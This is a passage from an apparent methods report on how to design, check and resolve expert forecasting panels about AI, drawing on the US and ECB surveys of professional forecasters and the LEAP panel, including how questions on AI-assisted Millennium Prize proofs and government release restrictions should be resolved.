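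Fixed dates avoid that trouble, since Farah can stop at 70%. They also suit policy, because governments plan for particular years. But the choice between fixed dates and fixed probabilities shifts the answers, as it did in the AI Impacts surveys, so a panel has to pick one format for each core question and keep it.

### Bins in the US survey

Members of the US SPF have put probabilities on ranges of inflation since 1968. The Philadelphia Fed's *Survey of Professional Forecasters Documentation* (2021) records seven layouts:

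| First survey | Bins | Lowest bin | Highest bin | Width of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 1968 | 15 | Below −3% | 10% or more | 1 point |
| Second quarter of 1973 | 15 | Below −1% | 12% or more | 1 point |
| Fourth quarter of 1974 | 15 | Below 3% | 16% or more | 1 point |
| Third quarter of 1981 | 6 | Below 4% | 12% or more | 2 points |
| Second quarter of 1985 | 6 | Below 2% | 10% or more | 2 points |
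| First quarter of 1992 | 10 | Below 0% | 8% or more | 1 point |
| First quarter of 2014 | 10 | Below 0% | 4% or more | 0.5 points |

Each change made sense at the time. The survey's managers raised the top bin as inflation rose in the 1970s, and the half-point bins of 2014 gave more detail around the Federal Reserve's 2% goal. But 4% is the only boundary that all seven layouts share, so the chance of inflation at 4% or more is the only probability a researcher can read directly from every layout. Even that series mixes target years as well as price indexes. Before the third quarter of 1981, members usually forecast the current year, but in some surveys, mostly in the fourth quarter, they forecast the next one.

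The bins for output growth changed most abruptly in the second quarter of 2020, during the pandemic shutdowns. Until then, the lowest bin was a fall in real GDP of more than 3% and the highest was growth of 6% or more. The staff moved these limits to −12% and 16% but kept the number of bins at eleven, so most of the other boundaries had to move. Only the boundaries at −3%, 0% and 4% remained. As a result, researchers can't compare the probability of growth between 2% and 3% before and after the change.

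The old bins would have been worse, because probability piles up in an open-ended bin. Suppose one forecaster in 2020 expected GDP to fall by anything from 4% to 12%, while another was certain of a 5% fall. In the old layout, both would have put 100% in the bottom bin, and a researcher who measured uncertainty by the spread of probability across bins would have judged both certain. The 2014 inflation bins have the same weakness at the top, where 4% and 9% inflation share a bin.

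If the panel puts more than about a tenth of its probability in an open-ended bin, the staff should split that bin and keep every existing boundary, so that later researchers can add the new bins together to recover the old one. An AI panel can avoid most such changes by starting with a very wide scale. For deaths from AI accidents in a given year, the scale could have one bin for zero and ten more starting at 1, 10, 100 and so on, with the last covering a billion or more. US forecasters fill in the same number of bins, eleven, for GDP.

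A layout may also influence what people believe, since an unsure panelist might assume that other experts expect the outcome to fall in the middle bins. The US survey's history can't show how strong this effect is, because the staff moved everyone to each new layout at the same time, often while the economy was also changing. An AI panel could measure the effect in one wave by randomly assigning half its members to bins that divide at 10, 100 and 1,000 deaths, and the rest to bins that divide at 100, 10,000 and 1 million. Because both layouts divide at 100, the staff could compare the chance each group gave to at least 100 deaths. If the first group gave 20% and the second gave 35%, the staff would know that the layout had affected the answers.

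### Rounded and mismatched answers

People tend to round probabilities to multiples of five or ten. This does little harm in the middle of the scale, where errors in both directions roughly cancel out, but it can badly distort small probabilities. If a panelist rounds to the nearest 5%, the panel records a rise in their belief from 2% to 3% as a jump from 0% to 5%. The staff can check each member's past answers, and if all of them are multiples of five, they should read a zero as "less than 2.5%" rather than as impossible.

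A person's point forecast can also disagree with their density forecast, and bins make this easy to test. Croushore's imaginary forecaster put 50% on growth of 3.0–3.9% and 25% on each adjacent bin. The median must therefore fall in the middle bin, and the mean must lie between about 3.0% and 3.9%, however the probability is spread within each bin. A point forecast of 4.5% from the same person would need an explanation.

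A panel's point forecasts can differ from the mean of its probability distribution without anyone having made a mistake. Allayioti and colleagues report that between late 2019 and mid-2021, the ECB panel's average point forecast for long-run inflation fell below 1.7%, while the mean of its combined probability distribution fell below 1.6%. One possible reason is that some members gave their most likely outcome as the point forecast and saw more risk of lower inflation than of higher inflation. Another is that members rely more on models for their point forecasts and more on judgement for their probabilities. To tell these explanations apart, staff have to ask panelists whether their point forecast is a mean, a median or a most likely value.

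Definitions can also create mismatches. The US survey asks for probabilities of GDP growth from one year's average to the next, but its "core" inflation measures compare the fourth quarters of the two years. If output is 100 for three quarters, rises to 104 in the fourth and stays there through the next year, growth in the second year is 3% when comparing annual averages (101 and 104) but zero when comparing fourth quarters. A forecaster who mixed up the two measures would seem incoherent without being wrong about the economy.

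### Whether the distributions are wide enough

One outcome can't prove a density forecast wrong, but a long record can show whether a panel is overconfident. For each past forecast, the analyst notes the percentile of the panel's distribution where the outcome fell. An outcome at the 20th percentile is one where the panel had given a 20% chance to anything up to that outcome. If the panel is well calibrated, then over many forecasts about a tenth of outcomes should fall below the 10th percentile, another tenth between the 10th and 20th, and so on.

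The ECB panel's inflation forecasts fail this test. Allayioti and colleagues found that too many outcomes fell in the highest and lowest tenths of the panel's combined distribution and too few in the middle, for forecasts both one and two years ahead. The combined distribution includes disagreement between members, so it is wider than a typical member's own. Members' average individual uncertainty about long-run inflation rose from around 0.5 percentage points in 1999–2008 to almost 0.7 in 2009–2019 and about 0.8 from 2020. But between 2020 and 2023, inflation exceeded the two-year-ahead point forecasts by an average of 5.2 percentage points.

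A hundred quarterly rounds provide less evidence than their number suggests. Two-year forecasts made in consecutive quarters cover mostly the same period, so one energy crisis can make several of them wrong. Twenty-five years contain only about twelve separate two-year periods. Still, there is no obvious reason to expect AI experts to do better than these professionals, who forecast a familiar statistic and see the result every month.

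An AI panel can run a simpler version of the test on questions that resolve early. About half of the outcomes should fall between a panelist's 25% and 75% quantiles. If only a quarter do, the panelist's ranges are too narrow. The staff could tell each panelist once a year what share of outcomes fell within their range. However, panelists who learn to widen their ranges for next year's investment may be no better at estimating the probability of a catastrophe in 2050.

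### Deadlines that draw nearer

The US density forecasts are fixed-event forecasts, which means the target date stays the same as it gets closer. They become narrower during the year even if forecasters learn nothing unusual. Suppose panelists forecast the number of AI accidents in a calendar year, and each month's figure varies independently with a standard deviation of 10. At the start of January, twelve months are unknown, and the standard deviation of the annual total is 10 × √12, or about 35. At the start of October, only three months are unknown, and the standard deviation has fallen by half to 10 × √3, or about 17.

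For the probability of a disaster by a fixed date, the effect is more misleading. Take an invented expert who always believes that the chance of some AI disaster is 1% a year:

asked at the start of 2027, by the end of 2050: 1 − 0.99²⁴ = 21.4%

asked at the start of 2041, by the end of 2050: 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%

A chart of this expert's answers would show worry falling by more than half. But the expert would answer 9.6% both times if asked a fixed-horizon question, such as the chance of a disaster within the next ten years.

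The ECB asks members to forecast inflation both for several calendar years and for one and two years after the latest available data. On average, 58 members answer for calendar years but only 51 for the rolling horizons, perhaps because their employers already publish calendar-year forecasts. The survey's longest horizon is four calendar years ahead in the first two rounds of each year and five in the last two.

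For the US survey, researchers have to construct the fixed horizon themselves. One simple method is to average the forecasts for this year and next, weighting each by the share of the horizon that falls in that year. In the third quarter of 2026, the four quarters starting with the current one include two from 2026 and two from 2027, so each year's forecast gets half the weight. If the panel gave a 10% probability of output falling in 2026 and 20% in 2027, the weighted average would be 15%. In the fourth quarter, the weights would be a quarter and three-quarters, and the average would be 17.5%.

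These weights are plausible, but nothing guarantees that they produce a well-calibrated forecast. Ganics, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2021), in *From Fixed-event to Fixed-horizon Density Forecasts*, estimate the weights from the survey's record instead:

P(outcome ≤ *y*) = *w* × P(this year's figure ≤ *y*) + (1 − *w*) × P(next year's figure ≤ *y*)

For each past forecast, they find the percentile of the blended distribution at which the actual outcome fell, as in the test of the ECB panel. They then choose *w* to spread those percentiles as evenly as possible between 0 and 100. The weight can differ between quarters, but the weight on the current year can't rise as the year goes on. They re-estimate *w* on a moving window of past data because the survey's calibration has changed over time.

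Using surveys from 1981 to early 2020, Ganics and colleagues produced forecasts of growth and inflation four quarters ahead that were well calibrated and competitive in accuracy with leading statistical models. The blended distributions could be lopsided or have more than one peak, particularly around the financial crisis. This makes sense when forecasters expect a bad year followed by a recovery.

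An AI panel could eventually use this method for investment or electricity consumption. It can't for catastrophes, because estimating *w* requires a long list of outcomes. For these, conditional probabilities can do part of the job. Farah gives a 10% chance of her accident by 2030 and 30% by 2040. If 2030 ends without one and she has learned nothing else, her probability for 2040 should be

(30% − 10%) / (100% − 10%) = 22%

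The staff can calculate this figure from her 2027 answers. If she says 22% in 2031, she hasn't changed her mind, although her answer has fallen by eight points. If she says 30% again, she has become more worried.

### Fitting a curve to three quantiles

LEAP's organisers turn each panelist's three quantiles into a complete distribution so that they can combine forecasts across people. According to Murphy and colleagues, the organisers fit a beta distribution, a family of curves that runs between two fixed ends, to outcomes with both a minimum and a maximum, such as percentages. If an outcome has a limit on only one side, as investment does, they fit a gamma distribution, which has one fixed end and one long tail. A computer adjusts each curve to minimise the sum of the squared gaps between its 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles and the panelist's.

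A distribution fitted to a panelist's quantiles looks more informative than the quantiles themselves. Wadsworth and Niemi (2025) note that a set of quantiles holds less information than a full distribution, though many researchers fit one because it simplifies scoring and combining forecasts. With LEAP's format, a quarter of each panelist's probability lies below their lowest answer and another quarter above their highest, and the fitted curve alone determines how far those tails extend.

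In an invented example, a panelist forecasts the number of deaths from AI accidents in 2035 and gives quartiles of 21, 50 and 100. One gamma curve fits these answers almost exactly. On that curve, the chance of exceeding a given number halves with every 50 additional deaths. A second curve fits just as well and is identical up to 50 deaths, but beyond that the chance halves each time the number of deaths doubles.

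| More than this many deaths | Gamma curve | Second curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 25% | 25% |
| 200 | 6.3% | 12.5% |
| 400 | 0.4% | 6.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.0001% | 2.5% |

The panelist's three answers are consistent with either a one-in-a-million or a one-in-forty chance of more than 1,000 deaths. An analyst who published the gamma figure would be presenting a property of the gamma distribution as the panelist's opinion.

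Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that their results may be less reliable in the tails, and they follow good practice by reporting the panelists' original quantiles beside the fitted results. For questions about typical outcomes, the choice of curve probably matters little. When Ganics and colleagues fitted curves to the US survey's bins, a flexible, lopsided curve was on average hardly better than an ordinary bell curve, but it seemed to fit better during the recession of the late 2000s. The choice of curve matters most when people fear something unusual, and nearly all of a risk panel's questions are about such outcomes.

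A fitted curve can also misrepresent the views of an expert who sees two distinct possible futures. An expert might think that AI will assist about 10% of work hours if regulation is strict and about 70% if it isn't. A beta curve can't have two separate peaks between its ends, so the fit would put substantial probability around 40%, which the expert considers unlikely.

Dates raise the same problem. In LEAP's eighth wave, the median expert's 25% quantile for the arrival of AGI, if it arrives before 2100, was 2039. A reader can infer only that the chance of arrival by 2030 is between 0% and 25%. Murphy and colleagues point out that some earlier AI surveys filled such gaps by extending a curve back to earlier dates, which generally rules out sudden jumps. The panel should ask for the probability of arrival by 2030 directly if a government needs it.

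### Events that may never happen

In LEAP's AGI question, the median year of 2050 applied only if most of the panel agreed before 2100 that AGI exists, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. The Forecasting Research Institute also reports a 25% quantile of 2039 and a 75% quantile of 2065. For one person who held exactly the median views, the answers would fit together like this:

| By | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
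|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| Before 2100 | 100% | 80% |

This person thinks it more likely than not that the panel won't have agreed by 2050. Their overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional one reaches 50/80, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so their unconditional median is around 2057. The heading above the Institute's results gives 2050 without the condition, and readers could easily take it for the date by which experts see a 50% chance of AGI.

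The table describes one imaginary person. For a panel, the staff have to multiply each expert's two answers before taking the median, because they can't get the overall median by multiplying the two published ones. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 95%, 80% and 40%, and the chance that it arrives by 2050, if it arrives before 2100, at 70%, 30% and 50%. The medians are 80% and 50%, as in the table, and their product is 40%. But the experts' overall chances for 2050 are 66.5%, 24% and 20%, so the panel's median is 24%.

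When a survey asks directly for dates, "never" has to count as an answer. If five people say 2040, 2050, 2060, never and never, the median of the three dates is 2050. If "never" is treated as later than any date, the median of all five answers is 2060. A mean can't include "never", which is a good reason not to publish mean dates.

The missing 20% in LEAP's question is also ambiguous because it covers futures in which AGI never arrives, futures in which it arrives after 2100, and futures in which it exists but most panelists refuse to call it AGI. This ambiguity hardly matters for planning over the next few decades. A panel that cared about the difference could ask members to divide the remainder between "later" and "never", but no outcome would settle the "never" part.

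### Very small probabilities

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity's survival. A reader's comment on the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* compares the superforecasters' estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100, which were 0.38% for AI, 0.074% for nuclear war and 0.01% for engineered pathogens. On a form that accepted only whole percentages, all three would have become 0%, although the estimate for AI is 38 times the one for engineered pathogens.

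Allowing decimals isn't enough, because answers can also depend on whether the survey asks for percentages or odds. Another comment on the same post describes the Institute's survey of the public, in which asking for odds instead of percentages lowered the estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million, equivalent to going from 5% to 1 in 20 million.

The commenters proposed two explanations. One was that people mostly see percentages between 5 and 95, in elections for instance, and mostly see odds in connection with lotteries. Someone who wants to say "possible but very unlikely" then picks 1% when asked for a percentage and one in a million when asked for odds. The other was that the examples shown with the odds, many of them very improbable events, lowered people's answers more than the odds format did. If so, the same examples written as percentages would also have lowered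 the answers.

It isn't clear how far this applies to experts. An Institute employee, speaking personally, was surprised by the size of the effect but expected a smaller one in the tournament, because most of its experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. This is reasonable, but a reader replied that even an effect of three or four orders of magnitude would transform the results. A shift of three orders of magnitude would turn a median of 2% into 1 in 50,000.

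A new panel could settle the matter for its own members in its first year, before it has a series to protect. The staff would divide 300 people at random into four groups of 75:

| | Common examples (a coin toss, a die roll) | Rare examples (death by lightning) |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| "1 in X" | Group 3 | Group 4 |

Comparing the rows would show the effect of the format, and comparing the columns would show the effect of the examples. If either effect were large, the panel should say so whenever it published a small probability. It would also have to keep the examples unchanged, along with the wording.

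A comment headed *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts* suggests measuring how reliably each forecaster handles small probabilities, then checking how the results change without those who do badly. A short test might ask which is larger, 0.05% or 1 in 2,500 (0.05%, since 1 in 2,500 is 0.04%), or what a risk of 0.1% a year adds up to over twenty years (about 2%). The staff should use the test scores only to produce a second set of figures, because removing people from the main series for poor arithmetic would change whose beliefs the panel measures.

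The same comment favours comparative judgements. A panelist who can't say whether a risk is 0.01% or 0.1% may still be able to say it is greater than the risk of a large asteroid strike. Comparisons are a useful check on a number, but if they replaced it, the series would depend on what panelists believe about asteroids.

### A recommended format

For events such as a large AI accident, the best core format is probabilities by fixed dates, together with one fixed-horizon question. Farah would fill in five boxes:

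| Question | Farah's answer |
|---|---|
| By the end of 2030 | 10% |
| By the end of 2040 | 30% |
| By the end of 2050 | 40% |
| By the end of 2100 | 70% |
| Within the next ten years (2027–2036) | 22% |

The fixed dates give a government forecasts for its planning years, and the ten-year question produces a series whose horizon stays the same length as 2050 approaches. After 2030, the staff can replace the 2030 box with one for 2060.

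For quantities such as deaths or damage, the panel should ask for the 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% quantiles, and separately for the probability of exceeding one or two thresholds that matter for policy. In the example with the two curves, asking for the probability of more than 1,000 deaths would have shown which curve the panelist believed. These questions take longer to answer than ones that ask for only three quantiles, so each wave can include only a few of them.

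If the founding experiment finds that the format makes little difference to the answers, panelists should be able to type any probability as either a percentage or "1 in X". If the format makes a large difference, the staff should choose one permanently. In either case, the screen should show the answer both ways before the panelist submits it. An extra zero after "1 in" makes a risk ten times smaller, and people are more likely to notice the mistake if they also see the percentage.

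The software can run most of the checks while the panelist is still on the page:

- Every probability lies between 0% and 100%, and the probabilities for a set of bins add up to 100%.
- Probabilities never fall as the deadline moves later, and quantiles never fall as their percentage rises.
- A worse disaster is no more likely than a milder one that includes it, so the chance of a million deaths can't exceed the chance of a thousand.
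- The ten-year answer fits between the fixed dates on either side. Farah's 22% passes because 2036 lies between 2030 (10%) and 2040 (30%).
- The panelist confirms the unstated remainder, which in Farah's case is a 30% chance that the accident happens after 2100 or never.

The US survey has done something similar since the first quarter of 2011. Its questionnaire shows forecasters whether their inflation forecasts for the next few years are consistent with their five- and ten-year averages, so they can correct any mistakes themselves. Because this check implicitly pushes everyone towards the same formula, the Philadelphia Fed has more confidence in the long-run answers.

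LEAP's organisers also repair answers after the survey. They move out-of-range values to the nearest limit, delete quantiles that are in the wrong order, and raise any forecast of the record FrontierMath score that is below the existing record. Their software should catch most such errors, but respondents can sometimes edit an answer after it has passed the checks. These repairs affect less than 1% of forecasts, so they can't have changed the main results much. But on a question about catastrophe, 1% of a panel of 300 is three people, and three very high answers could noticeably move the mean. It would be safer to run every check again when the wave closes and give members a few days to correct their own answers. Staff should keep the original entry beside any correction and note who made the change.

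## Writing the rules that decide what happened

Staff can see what a panel's experts believe as soon as a wave closes, but they can judge whether the experts were right only later, when people will often disagree about what happened. Staff should therefore write each question's resolution criteria before anyone forecasts, while nobody knows which side the wording will favour.

### The parts of a rule

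A complete rule settles seven matters. Here they are for an invented question, whether US real GDP will fall in the first quarter of 2030:

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Event | Real GDP is lower than in the previous quarter, after seasonal adjustment |
| Source | The US Bureau of Economic Analysis |
| Data vintage | The third estimate, which normally comes out in June |
| Deadline | The quarter ends on March 31, 2030; the staff record the outcome by July 31 |
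| Judge | The panel's data manager, with a check by an economist outside the staff |
| Fallback | If there is no third estimate by July 31, the latest one available; if there is none at all, a majority of three outside economists |
| Annulment | Only if those economists can't find enough data to vote |

The deadline has two dates because evidence usually arrives after the event. With only the first date, someone could argue that a fall in output didn't count because nobody knew about it by March 31.

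The data vintage is the version of a statistic available on a given date. It looks like a technicality, but in 2015 it would have decided the answer. The Bureau published four different figures for growth in the first quarter of that year within about three months:

| Published in 2015 | Growth in the first quarter, annual rate | Did output fall? |
|---|---|---|
| April | 0.2% | No |
| May | −0.7% | Yes |
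| June | −0.2% | Yes |
| July | 0.6% | No |

A 5% forecast of a fall would have looked good in April, bad in May and June, and good again in July. Early estimates settle a question sooner, but later ones use more complete data. Either choice is defensible if panelists know about it when they answer. The staff should also save the other estimates so researchers can later check whether the choice affected the panel's record.

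LEAP's question about AI-assisted work hours has a similar problem. Its 2% baseline later became 4.1%, which Murphy and colleagues say is the midpoint of a range from 1.6% to 6.6% in the revised study. A future edition of the study, or a similar study that an expert panel selects, will settle the question. If the gap between the two baselines persists, one method would give a figure of 18% of work hours for the same 2030 workplace where the other would give about 9%. The first result would match the median expert's forecast, while the second would fall at the bottom of that expert's middle range. To prevent this, the staff should specify the survey question, the method of calculation and which point in any published range counts.

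A baseline can also be wrong. In a question about jobs, LEAP showed its panelists a total of 4,530,000 workers in a sample of blue-collar occupations, but the correct total was 4,178,000. The growth rate printed below the total was right, so the mistake probably did little harm. But if a future employee measured change from the printed total, unchanged employment would appear to have fallen by almost 8%. Staff should decide in advance whether a corrected baseline replaces the printed one.

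LEAP's fallbacks vary in strength. If the US government stops reporting on one of the 16 occupations in the jobs question, the staff will use the closest broader category, a simple rule that leaves little room for argument. Another question concerns the share of scientific papers whose abstracts mention AI methods. If nobody has updated the original study by January 31, 2031, the organisers will repeat it or pay someone else to. But the list of keywords used to identify these papers isn't public. Whoever repeats the study may have to rebuild the list, and any differences would change the share. The organisers should ask the original researchers for a copy now, while they are easy to find.

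### Two proofs and an unresolved question

In its second wave, in August and September 2025, LEAP asked whether AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for solving each. Mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would do either by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

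The criteria in the LEAP paper have three main parts:

- The answer is yes if there are "Credible reports by CMI that a solution has been found" (CMI is the Clay institute), whether "by AI or humans who testify to substantial AI assistance".
- Assistance is substantial if most of a panel of five specialist mathematicians agree that the AI-assisted part is "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI".
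- Without a credible report from Clay, the answer is no.

AI has since produced or helped to produce two such proofs. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published in September 2026, proves that the equations describing how fluids move can break down. In the proof, a fluid that starts at rest, under a smooth outside force, reaches unlimited speed in a finite time. A group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof within 88 hours of the effort's start. Another OpenAI model took 17 more hours to translate it into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

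On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the Lean community verified it. Mowshowitz also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that one week earlier, forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035.

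Both theorems are proved, but someone applying LEAP's criteria still has to check that each proof answers the official problem. A reporter wondered in The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* whether a breakdown under an applied force qualifies. It does, because proving any one of the four statements in the official description, A to D, settles the problem. Statements C and D allow a smooth outside force, and OpenAI's proof establishes both. LEAP's criteria don't mention the official description, and one sentence naming it would have prevented this confusion.

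AI's share of the work is harder to judge. Quanta Magazine credits AI in its headline, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), but credits "Mathematicians at OpenAI" in the summary. OpenAI's staff chose the problem and gave different versions of it to different groups of agents. When some agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and showed them that solution. The staff also passed useful ideas between groups.

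Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw that work, but can't rule out that anonymised data from the mathematicians' use of its products helped improve its models. The dispute matters much less to LEAP's question than to the people involved, because AI agents produced the proof regardless of which humans deserve credit.

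The test for joint work by people and AI has a more serious flaw. The five mathematicians must decide whether the AI-assisted part could have been produced without AI, but the criteria don't specify by when. Given another century, people might well have proved the Riemann hypothesis unaided. Mowshowitz mentions that the mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo has a 940-page draft of a different potential proof, which he considers far from ready. A better test would be whether people without AI would probably have found a proof before the question's deadline.

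Clay's prize is a separate matter, and it takes years by design. Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) requires publication in a suitable refereed outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. A committee then examines the solution. Anyone who thought LEAP's question was about the prize therefore had much less time to work with:

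| LEAP's deadline | Latest publication date for a prize by then | Median expert's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | End of 2025 | 10% |
| End of 2030 | End of 2028 | 20% |
| End of 2040 | End of 2038 | 60% |

The survey wave closed on September 15, 2025. Because the prize requires a two-year wait after publication, a journal would have had to publish the solution within about 15 weeks for a prize to be awarded by the end of 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute found that many panelists with low forecasts cited this wait as a reason to consider the first two dates almost impossible. But LEAP's criteria require only a report that a solution has been found, not an award. If half of a panel gave a 19% chance of a proof and the other half gave a 1% chance of a prize, the average would be 10%, which matches neither group's forecast.

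The prize might never be awarded, because OpenAI doesn't intend to claim it and the two-year wait won't begin unless someone publishes the proof in a suitable journal. The prediction market question *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* accepts either a peer-reviewed paper or an "officially accepted CMI submission". Clay doesn't accept direct submissions, so whoever wrote the question probably hadn't read the prize rules.

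It isn't even clear whether the Clay Mathematics Institute has reported that a solution exists. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) welcomed the news that the problem "has apparently been settled". Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (December 4, 2026) is more enthusiastic about the Riemann hypothesis, and calls the announcement that a proof had been "found and formally verified" a moment of enormous historic significance. The update adds that reaching a rigorous human understanding of the proof will be arduous, and that Clay still values an unhurried evaluation.

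A lenient reader would accept the December statement as a credible report of a solution, but a strict reader would say Clay has only commented on other people's announcements. LEAP's staff can't ask Clay to settle this, because Clay's rules forbid it to respond to requests to recognise a solution. If Clay had made no comment, LEAP's fallback would have resolved the question as "no", even with a public, computer-checked proof.

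The Forecasting Research Institute doesn't appear to have resolved the question by early December 2026, and it doesn't have to before the end of 2027. The lenient reading seems better because the criteria call for a report, not a verdict. If the five mathematicians confirm that AI's help with the Riemann proof was substantial, the answer should be yes for all three dates. A future panel should ask separately whether a complete proof will exist, whether AI will have found its central idea, and whether the Clay Mathematics Institute will award the prize.

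### A restriction that came after release

LEAP's median expert had given a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The first difficult case for this question came on June 12, 2026, two days after the ninth wave closed, when a US order cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The order didn't count because it came after the models' release.

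The Forecasting Research Institute was right to follow its own wording. Some panelists had forecast late dates because they expected governments to regulate how people deploy and use models rather than block their release. Counting the June order would have penalised these panelists for an event that fitted their expectations.

Because the timing settled the case, the staff didn't have to decide whether the order, an export-control directive, was issued on "safety grounds", or whether a partial ban, covering only foreigners, counted as a restriction. A future order issued before a release could raise both of these harder questions, and the timing wouldn't settle the case.

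Companies also release models in stages. Suppose a company gives a new model to 50 business customers, and a government then forbids a wider release. Or suppose an official calls the company with concerns, and the company voluntarily postpones the launch. A clear rule might require a legally binding order that takes effect before the general public can use the model. Under that rule, the first case would count but the second wouldn't.

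A ministry that wants to know how likely governments are to intervene probably cares about all these cases. The panel could ask separately for the probability of a binding order before release and the probability of one afterwards. The June directive would have settled the second question and left the first open. Two questions would give the ministry more information than a single broad one, and the staff would have less reason to stretch the wording when an important event fell just outside it.

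### When the panel decides the outcome

Some outcomes have no statistic and no obvious outside judge. When data for an ordinary question are unavailable, LEAP's organisers plan to ask panelists for their best estimate of the true value on the resolution date. In a panel-resolved question, the panel's later answers are themselves the outcome. For example, LEAP asked what share of its expert panelists will still regard hallucination (making up false information) as a serious limitation of AI at the end of 2030. The median forecast was 35%. The format is sensible here because readers can see that the forecast concerns expert opinion.

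The first wave's scenario question used the same format, but readers wanted to know something else. LEAP asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" slow, moderate or rapid progress at the end of 2030. The experts' average for rapid progress was 23%, which the first version of the LEAP paper presented as the chance of that scenario. Three invented panelists show why the two claims differ:

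| Panelist | Belief about the vote in 2030 | Expected share for "rapid" | Chance that most choose "rapid" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gita | Exactly 23% will choose it | 23% | 0% |
| Hugo | 23% chance that everyone will; otherwise nobody will | 23% | 23% |
| Ines | 40% chance that 57.5% will; otherwise nobody will | 23% | 40% |

Gita is certain that rapid progress won't be the majority view, but she gives the same answer as Ines, who thinks it has a 40% chance. In general, someone who expects a share of 23% could put the chance of a majority anywhere from zero to just under 46%:

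largest possible chance of a majority: 23% / 50% = 46%

The original interpretation works for Hugo, who expects a unanimous panel, but only if he also trusts the panel to be right. Gita, Hugo and Ines would be indistinguishable in the data, so nobody can recover the experts' real probabilities from their answers.

The Forecasting Research Institute released the paper on November 10, 2025. Four days later, Yarrow Bouchard published *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. Bouchard first objected to the choice of scenarios and added the point about percentages in an update later that day. After titotal also took up the issue, the Institute changed the paper and its launch post. The corrected text reports that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario, which is what the question asked about. The Institute handled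 the criticism well, but copies of the first version still contain the old claim.

The result of a vote held years from now also depends on who is on the panel at the time. For the scenario question, LEAP's criteria list the panel as 40% computer scientists, 10% economists, 15% industry staff and 35% policy specialists. If the panel's makeup changes significantly, the organisers will recruit a panel with the listed proportions. For the question on AI's limitations, due for a vote only a month later, the criteria list 30% computer scientists and 20% economists, and the organisers will try reweighting before they recruit anyone. The difference probably matters little, because the professions' forecasts have been so similar, but using one set of proportions for both votes would be simpler.

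Quotas for each profession can't preserve the mix of opinions within it. Suppose that 30 members of a 100-person panel would choose "rapid" and 70 wouldn't. If 30 of the 70 lose interest in AI and leave, the share choosing "rapid" rises from 30% to 43%, although neither AI nor anyone's opinion has changed. Recruiting 30 people from the same professions would restore the old share only if they thought like those who left.

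The problem grows as forecasts reach further ahead. LEAP asks its panelists when, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. Many of the people who might vote in the 2090s haven't been born. Someone who grows up with machines that prove famous theorems may expect much more of AGI than today's experts do. To answer well in 2026, a panelist has to predict both the technology and the standards of people who may judge it seventy years later.

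The founders can at least measure changes in these standards. They could write six short descriptions of imaginary AI systems and ask the panel every five years which ones are AGI. If 70% of the founding members say one of the systems is AGI but only 40% of the members in 2045 do, researchers will know the standard has risen. The staff should also hold a practice vote on the real question each year, so forecasters can see how the panel tends to judge.

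It is better not to promise a resolution for some questions. LEAP's organisers told panelists they would never resolve the question about where AI falls on a scale of technologies, because it is inherently subjective. The answers still show what experts believe, but staff need another way to reward careful answers.

### Annulling a question

When there is no fair way to choose an outcome, the staff have to annul the question, recording no outcome and scoring nobody on it. They should still keep the question and its forecasts public, as Bright Line Watch does. On that group's page, the label on a closed question shows when the forecasting platform Metaculus recorded its decision, which can be later than the event. An AI panel should store both dates, because if an accident happens on June 1 and the staff record it on June 20, a confident forecast from June 10 is not evidence of foresight.

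Annulling questions can also bias a panel's record. In a hypothetical example, a panel gives each of 20 possible AI accidents a 40% chance, and eight of them happen, as its forecasts implied. AI's role in four of the eight is hard to prove, so the staff annul those questions. Only four of the remaining 16 accidents happened (25%), so the panel appears to have overestimated the risk. The accidents that didn't happen caused no such disputes, so annulment removed only questions about accidents that did.

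Staff can show how much this matters by calculating the record twice, counting every annulled question first as "yes" and then as "no". In the example, the share of accidents that happened would be between 20% and 40%. Staff should also annul a question only if neither the source nor any fallback can provide enough evidence, or if the wording has two equally natural readings that give opposite answers.

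LEAP's organisers dropped their question about AI in schools for the second reason, years before anyone could know the outcome. That is the best time to annul a question. When the outcome is already known, the people deciding on annulment shouldn't see the forecasts, because they may be tempted to spare the panel an embarrassing result.

### A model rule for an AI harm event

The following invented rule applies LEAP's thresholds for a major AI-driven harm event (50 deaths or $100 billion in damage) to a ten-year question asked at the start of 2027:

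| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Event | One fault, accident or attack kills at least 50 people or causes at least $100 billion in damage (in 2026 dollars) within 12 months. Without the AI system, harm on that scale would probably not have happened within the following year. Killings that armed forces intend in war belong to a separate question. |
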